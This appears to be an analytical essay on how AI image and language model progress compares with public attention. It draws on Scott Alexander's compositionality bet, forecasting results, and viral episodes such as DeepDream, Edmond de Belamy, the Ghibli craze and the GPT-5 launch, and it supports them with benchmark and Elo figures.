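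In September 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory. Alexander had persuaded Google to run the prompts through Imagen, with robots replacing the humans because Google didn't let the model draw people. He counted three scenes as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his professional evaluators to check the images. They accepted only the one of the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail. The robot didn't look much like a farmer, its surroundings were hard to recognize as a cathedral, and the ball it held was more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait before counting the bet as won.

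Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results.

| Pictures from | Model | Scenes right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Chen's evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

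ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right about the earlier models, which had produced some scenes correctly by coincidence.

He won the bet comfortably, but his guess of a few months was far too short. The models took two and a half to three years, depending on whether one accepts the Imagen 3 pictures. Other informed people made the same mistake. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether Chen would grant the win during 2023. The page shows a forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, and Alexander gives 62% from prediction markets. The answer was no. A single failed forecast proves little, especially at 62%, but it suggests that after the models of 2022 surprised people, some of them started expecting too much.

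In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won but objects to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, and 4o failed four times in a row to draw a stage whose figures included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. A model trained on the five scenes would make general progress look faster than it was.

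Alexander and Vitor made their bet after seeing DALL-E 2's pictures, and neither had written down in 2021 what he expected from 2022, so the bet tests only what they expected after DALL-E 2. Alexander thought the flaws would disappear in months, while Vitor suspected that fixing them might need a revolution in AI. The two had much the same information, so knowing about the research did not lead everyone to the same expectation.

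Even people who followed the research could not always test the newest models. Alexander wrote in June that, for all he knew, some larger model had already fixed the flaws. Google had announced Imagen the month before, but it took him three months to find someone who would run his prompts on it.

### Surprise at a steady trend

Experts can be surprised even when progress stays on trend. Suppose quality on some scale doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40. Someone who saw the rise from 10 to 20 and expects another gain of the same size will predict 30 and be surprised by 40. By AI Impacts' formula, the rise to 40 comes a year early relative to a straight-line trend but exactly on time relative to an exponential one.

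About a year ahead, forecasters in the Metaculus tournament expected the best program for finding objects in MS-COCO photographs to score 58.9 by January 2022. It scored 63.3, although scores over time show no obvious jump. For an index of image classification, the early forecasts were close to the eventual result, but forecasters lowered them as months passed without a new record. A field can improve steadily over several years and still look stalled between papers. This is one way progress can look smooth in retrospect and sudden at the time, as Yudkowsky argued against Christiano in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarizes.

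Some experts' comments from 2022 suggest they were surprised by how fast the technology was improving. Mike Cook, who studies computational creativity at King's College London, told MIT Technology Review that it had moved so fast that people were revising their first impressions before they had got used to it. Gwern wrote that year that no kind of AI model, including image generators, had clearly reached the end of its scaling curve, which relates size and computing power to performance, and therefore expected that developers could use ten times more computing power without wasting it. Someone with that view could have found the new pictures remarkable but still thought they had arrived roughly when expected.

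Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Roose that people used to be impressed that a program had "kind of" written a sentence, but now they enjoyed what it wrote or didn't realize that a machine had written it. Reactions could change in this way even if the programs improved steadily.

The surprise at guidance is harder to explain as a misreading of a trend, because guidance greatly improved the pictures without making the model larger.

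## Public reactions to AI images before and after 2022

AI images have drawn public attention several times, sometimes for poor pictures. If attention normally followed technical progress, the largest reactions should have come with the largest improvements. Five cases from before and after 2022 help test this.

| Case | Ability first shown | Public could use it | When attention came |
|---|---|---|---|
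| DeepDream | 17 June 2015 | 1 July 2015 | Summer 2015 |
| *Edmond de Belamy* | 2017, in similar portraits | 2017, for people who could run code | October 2018 |
| Studio Ghibli pictures | May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | Late March 2025 |
| ChatGPT caricatures | December 2025 at the latest | December 2025 at the latest | February 2026 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 21 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | From April 2026 |

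### DeepDream and the Christie's sale

Google engineers made DeepDream to find out what a network that sorts photographs into categories had learned. The program passes a photograph through the network, picks one of its layers, and changes the pixels slightly to strengthen whatever that layer responded to. If part of a cloud looks faintly like a dog to the network, it looks a little more like one after the first round, so the response is stronger in the second. After many rounds the sky is full of dogs. (Dogs turned up everywhere because about 120 of the thousand categories in the training photographs were breeds of dog.)

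DeepDream pictures spread quickly after Google described the method on its research blog. Google published the code two weeks later, and websites soon let anyone upload a photograph. An auction of DeepDream pictures in San Francisco the following February raised about $98,000.

DeepDream's pictures were less realistic than the photographs they started from. FID didn't exist until 2017, so there is no quality score to compare, and DeepDream couldn't follow a written prompt. A delayed release can't explain the attention either, because the public had to wait only two weeks. People seem to have liked the pictures because they had never seen anything like them. If that novelty counts as a new capability, none of the usual quality measurements would detect it.

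On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait of an imaginary man in black, for $432,500. The auction house had expected $7,000 to $10,000. Obvious, a group of three young Frenchmen, had made the portrait with a generative adversarial network trained on about 15,000 older portraits. They had relied heavily on code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, had put online for free, and many artists who worked with AI complained that he deserved much of the credit. By the time of the sale, anyone who could run Barrat's code had been able to make similar pictures for about a year.

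Less than a month before the sale, researchers working with DeepMind described BigGAN, which cut the best FID on small ImageNet pictures from 18.65 to under 10. Its dogs and landscapes were far more convincing as photographs than the Belamy portrait was as a painting. BigGAN impressed specialists but got far less general press coverage than the sale. Like Allen's prize in Colorado, the sale gave reporters a surprising result from a familiar institution and a quarrel about who deserved it. The price doesn't show how many people cared, because two determined bidders were enough to produce it.

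### The Studio Ghibli craze

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, built into its GPT-4o model. Within days, many people had posted photographs of their families, pets and famous news events on social media, redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

OpenAI had shown this ability ten months earlier, when it unveiled GPT-4o in May 2024. The presentation was mostly about speech, but The Decoder's *GPT-4o has a few tricks up its sleeve* lists image samples from OpenAI's website, including photographs of people redrawn in cartoon styles. Another sample tested whether the model could depict a stack of three cubes with the right letters and colors in the right order, and six of the seven pictures were correct.

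That week, Greg Brockman also posted a picture of a man writing on a blackboard, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI President Shares The First Image Created By GPT-4o*. The Decoder's *DALL-E 4 could be much better than DALL-E 3* said existing image models couldn't match the picture's correctly drawn logo and handwriting. In *Unable to replicate GPT-4o capabilities*, on OpenAI's user forum, a user tried to reproduce the samples but couldn't because the feature wasn't available.

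The samples were public and at least one news site had recognized their quality, but there was no craze. People saw only what OpenAI chose to show them, whereas in April 2022 outsiders with early access to DALL-E 2 could post whatever they liked. The Ghibli pictures were also more personal. People could enjoy someone else's DALL-E 2 picture of an otter in a spacesuit, but they needed access themselves to turn their own wedding photographs into cartoons.

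The reaction was enormous:

- Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025) cites an estimate from the research firm Similarweb that ChatGPT's average weekly users passed 150 million for the first time that year.
- Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, reports that the sign-ups came within a single hour, whereas ChatGPT had needed five days to reach its first million users in 2022.
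- The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* gives OpenAI's figures of over 130 million users and over 700 million images, or about five images each.

That comes to about 100 million images a day, 25 times as many as DALL-E 2's users were making in November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software companies, reports 100 million new sign-ups in the first week. If that is right, sign-ups averaged nearly 600,000 an hour, and the hour Altman described had less than twice the average.

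Much of this growth came from OpenAI putting the generator in ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience. Lazzaro (2025), in *OpenAI and Microsoft add new image generation and AI agent features*, presented the launch as a display of platform advantage. DALL-E 2 had required a separate account and, for months, an invitation. Hobbyists had published a version of Stable Diffusion for Ghibli-style pictures in 2022, but using it well took some skill. As with Lensa, a mass audience came when ordinary people could get good results from a familiar app.

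### How much better the 2025 model was

The new model was clearly better than its predecessors, but the size of the improvement depends on the task. For its *Text to Image Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis has people choose between pictures without knowing which models made them, and converts the votes into Elo ratings. In the September 2026 ratings, DALL-E 2 has 542 points, DALL-E 3 has 776, and GPT Image 1, the version of the 2025 model for developers, has 1010.

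OpenAI's two steps were therefore 234 points each, enough for people to prefer the newer model about 79% of the time. The first step took 17 months, from DALL-E 2's unveiling in April 2022 to DALL-E 3's in September 2023. The second step, to the model that caused the craze, took 18 months, which was about the same pace.

Compared with other companies' models, it was slightly early. The best earlier model on the list is Google's Imagen 3 from December 2024, with 915 points. AI Impacts' formula, with a straight-line trend from DALL-E 2's listed date of September 2022, gives:

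past yearly rate = (915 − 542) ÷ 2.25 = 166 points a year

GPT Image 1: (1010 − 915) ÷ 166 − 0.25 = 0.3 years, or about four months

If the model that OpenAI showed in May 2024 was already as good as the one it released, it was nine months ahead of OpenAI's earlier pace. The May 2024 version may well have been worse, since OpenAI could have kept training it for most of a year. The 2024 samples aren't enough to tell, because OpenAI chose them. Even at release, many of the samples in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) were the best of about eight or sixteen attempts.

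*GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects its prompt requested, in the right numbers, colors and positions. GPT-4o scored 0.84, well above DALL-E 3 at 0.67 but barely above HiDream-I1, an open model, at 0.83. However, GenEval is a poor guide to what people like. Janus-Pro, another open model, scored 0.80, but people rate it slightly below DALL-E 2 on Artificial Analysis' list.

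The gap was wider when Yan and colleagues tried prompts that require some knowledge, such as one asking how an octopus behaves in danger, where the picture should show it releasing ink. GPT-4o scored 0.80, and the next-best model scored 0.50. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check each detail of a picture against its prompt. They found that open models were particularly weak at depicting actions and following grammar, such as a "not" in the prompt, but that the leading open and closed models both struggled with logical reasoning.

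But the Ghibli craze was about transforming existing photographs, and the measured gain in image editing was very large. On a benchmark of editing instructions, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 0.929, compared with 0.572 for the best method from before 2025. In one test, it changed a cat's reflection in a mirror to a tiger in the same pose and left the real cat alone, which none of the four other methods shown managed. A GPT model graded the edits, and the researchers warn that its scores can miss changes in color and proportions, but a lead this large is hard to dismiss. There are too few earlier scores to calculate how many years of progress it represents.

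The craze therefore supports more than one explanation. The ten-month delay fits the visibility account, and the editing scores fit the capability account. The craze also fits the threshold account, because a family portrait isn't useful if the children are unrecognizable. Reuters and the other reports counted users and images, and those counts aren't enough to separate these causes.

### Two cases from 2026

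Caricatures made with ChatGPT became fashionable in the first week of February 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *AI Watch* (2026). People uploaded a photograph and asked for a caricature of themselves and their job "based on everything you know about me". Creative Bloq's *This viral AI caricature trend is everywhere* called the trend the first big social media craze of the year.

OpenAI had not released a new image model that week. ChatGPT's current model, GPT Image 1.5, had been available to everyone since 16 December, seven weeks earlier, and had hardly advanced the state of the art. Artificial Analysis rates it at 1105 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, released the month before, at 1100, a difference well within the margin of error. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Caricature Trend Guide* said that other companies' models could make similar pictures. The prompt was new, and anyone could copy it.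 It worked best for people whose earlier chats had given ChatGPT plenty of material, which may be why so many of them found the results funny or a bit unsettling.

The caricature trend is the clearest example of public attention without a matching change in what image models could do or who could use them. There seems to be no reliable count of the caricatures, though, so the trend may have been much smaller than the Ghibli craze.

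In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which runs on a model called GPT Image 2. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) explains that the system uses a reasoning model to plan the layout and check the spelling of any text before drawing. On Arena, another site where people vote between unlabeled pictures, it led by over 240 points, the largest gap in the ranking's history. A lead of that size means winning about 80% of comparisons with the next best model.

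Artificial Analysis' voters were much less impressed. In the site's June 2026 ratings, GPT Image 2 scored 1339 and the next model 1265, a 74-point lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Arena and Artificial Analysis use different prompts and voters, and by June other companies had released new models. Artificial Analysis has since rescaled its ratings, so the June figures can't be compared with the September ones, but in the September list GPT Image 2 leads the best model that preceded it by only 47 points. Arena's ratings alone would suggest a clear jump, while Artificial Analysis' would suggest a good but fairly ordinary step.

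The Free Press Journal's *India tops ChatGPT Images usage* reports that users in India alone made over a billion images with the new generator in less than a month, or at least 33 million a day. But ChatGPT had grown a great deal since 2025, and without the figure for March 2026 we can't tell how much of this was a sudden rise.

If Arena's voters are right, this is the best candidate for frontier capability, public access and public use all rising together. The Ghibli craze is the better documented case of attention and accessible capability rising together, since anyone could suddenly edit pictures far better than before. Frontier capability may have risen earlier, because some version of the model had existed since at least May 2024.

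### ChatGPT and GPT-5

Among language models, a modest technical change in 2022 came with one of the fastest increases in use that any product had seen. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November and had a million users in five days. Its underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and developers had been paying to use similar models for months. OpenAI had improved on these by training ChatGPT to hold a conversation, but the larger changes were that it was free and that people could use it by typing to it.

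With GPT-5, in August 2025, nearly the reverse happened. Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, acknowledged good progress on many fronts but wrote that it was "not the huge leap forward people long expected", yet its gain over GPT-4 was large. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it in half its attempts. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Epoch finds both gains consistent with the long-term trend.

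The time horizon grew 36-fold (5.2 doublings) in the roughly 33 months before GPT-4 and 25-fold (4.6 doublings) in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It therefore doubled about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and about every six months after it. By this measure, progress had sped up slightly when people complained that it was slowing down.

One reason for the disappointment is that the public had already seen most of the progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5* that people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 ignored the gains from GPT-4o and the reasoning models released in between. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, the best score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 147.1 with its o3 in April 2025. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress that anyone with a subscription could follow before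 GPT-5 was released.

Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would see a 25-fold gain. If developers had spread the same gain over six equal releases, each would have been only about 1.7 times better than the last (1.7 to the sixth power is about 25). This is the opposite of the earlier invented example, in which a laboratory withheld two years of steady progress and released it in a day.

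Release schedules did change in this direction. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* uses Epoch's index to show that GPT-4 led for about a year, and that the lead then changed hands 17 times, with the typical leader lasting about seven weeks. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* says that after GPT-4, companies began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that progress on tests had felt slower for a while because releases were frequent and each one improved less on the last.

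The choice of test also made GPT-5 look worse. A *New Scientist* reporter told Obsolete that GPT-4 had raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 44% to 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. No model could have repeated that 42-point gain, because only 14 points were left. Mowshowitz lists other causes of the disappointment that were unrelated to the trend, including usage limits, missing features and a fault in the system that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. It's hard to say how much of the disappointment a smooth launch would have prevented.

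### Why famous cases can't give a rate

These cases show that a surge of attention doesn't always mean a leap in technology. Crude pictures drew wide attention in 2015 and 2018, and the caricature craze needed no new model. But the cases don't show how often attention and capability diverge, because each was chosen because it was famous or made a good contrast. Models that improved a little and got a little attention tend to be forgotten, though they may be the most common kind.

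A fairer approach is to choose models by their measured improvement and only then look at how people reacted. Artificial Analysis' September 2026 list allows a rough attempt. These are the five largest increases in the best rating on the list:

| Model | Released | Rating | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 677 | 129 |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 99 |
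| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | 98 |
| GPT Image 1 | March 2025 | 1010 | 95 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1100 | 72 |

The first three gains were at least as large as GPT Image 1's, but none of those models set off anything close to the Ghibli craze. This suggests the size of an improvement poorly predicts the size of the reaction, at least among large improvements. However, the list leaves out Midjourney's versions from 2022 and most of 2023, so it probably overstates Stable Diffusion XL's gain. It also ranks only pictures made from text alone, so it misses the editing ability that mattered so much in 2025.

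Even a complete list of crazes could be misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 big technical jumps and 1,000 small releases, and that half of the jumps and 3% of the small releases cause a craze. A jump is then about 17 times as likely as a small release to cause one. But small releases still account for 30 of the 40 crazes, so someone who looks only at the crazes may wrongly conclude that capability hardly matters.
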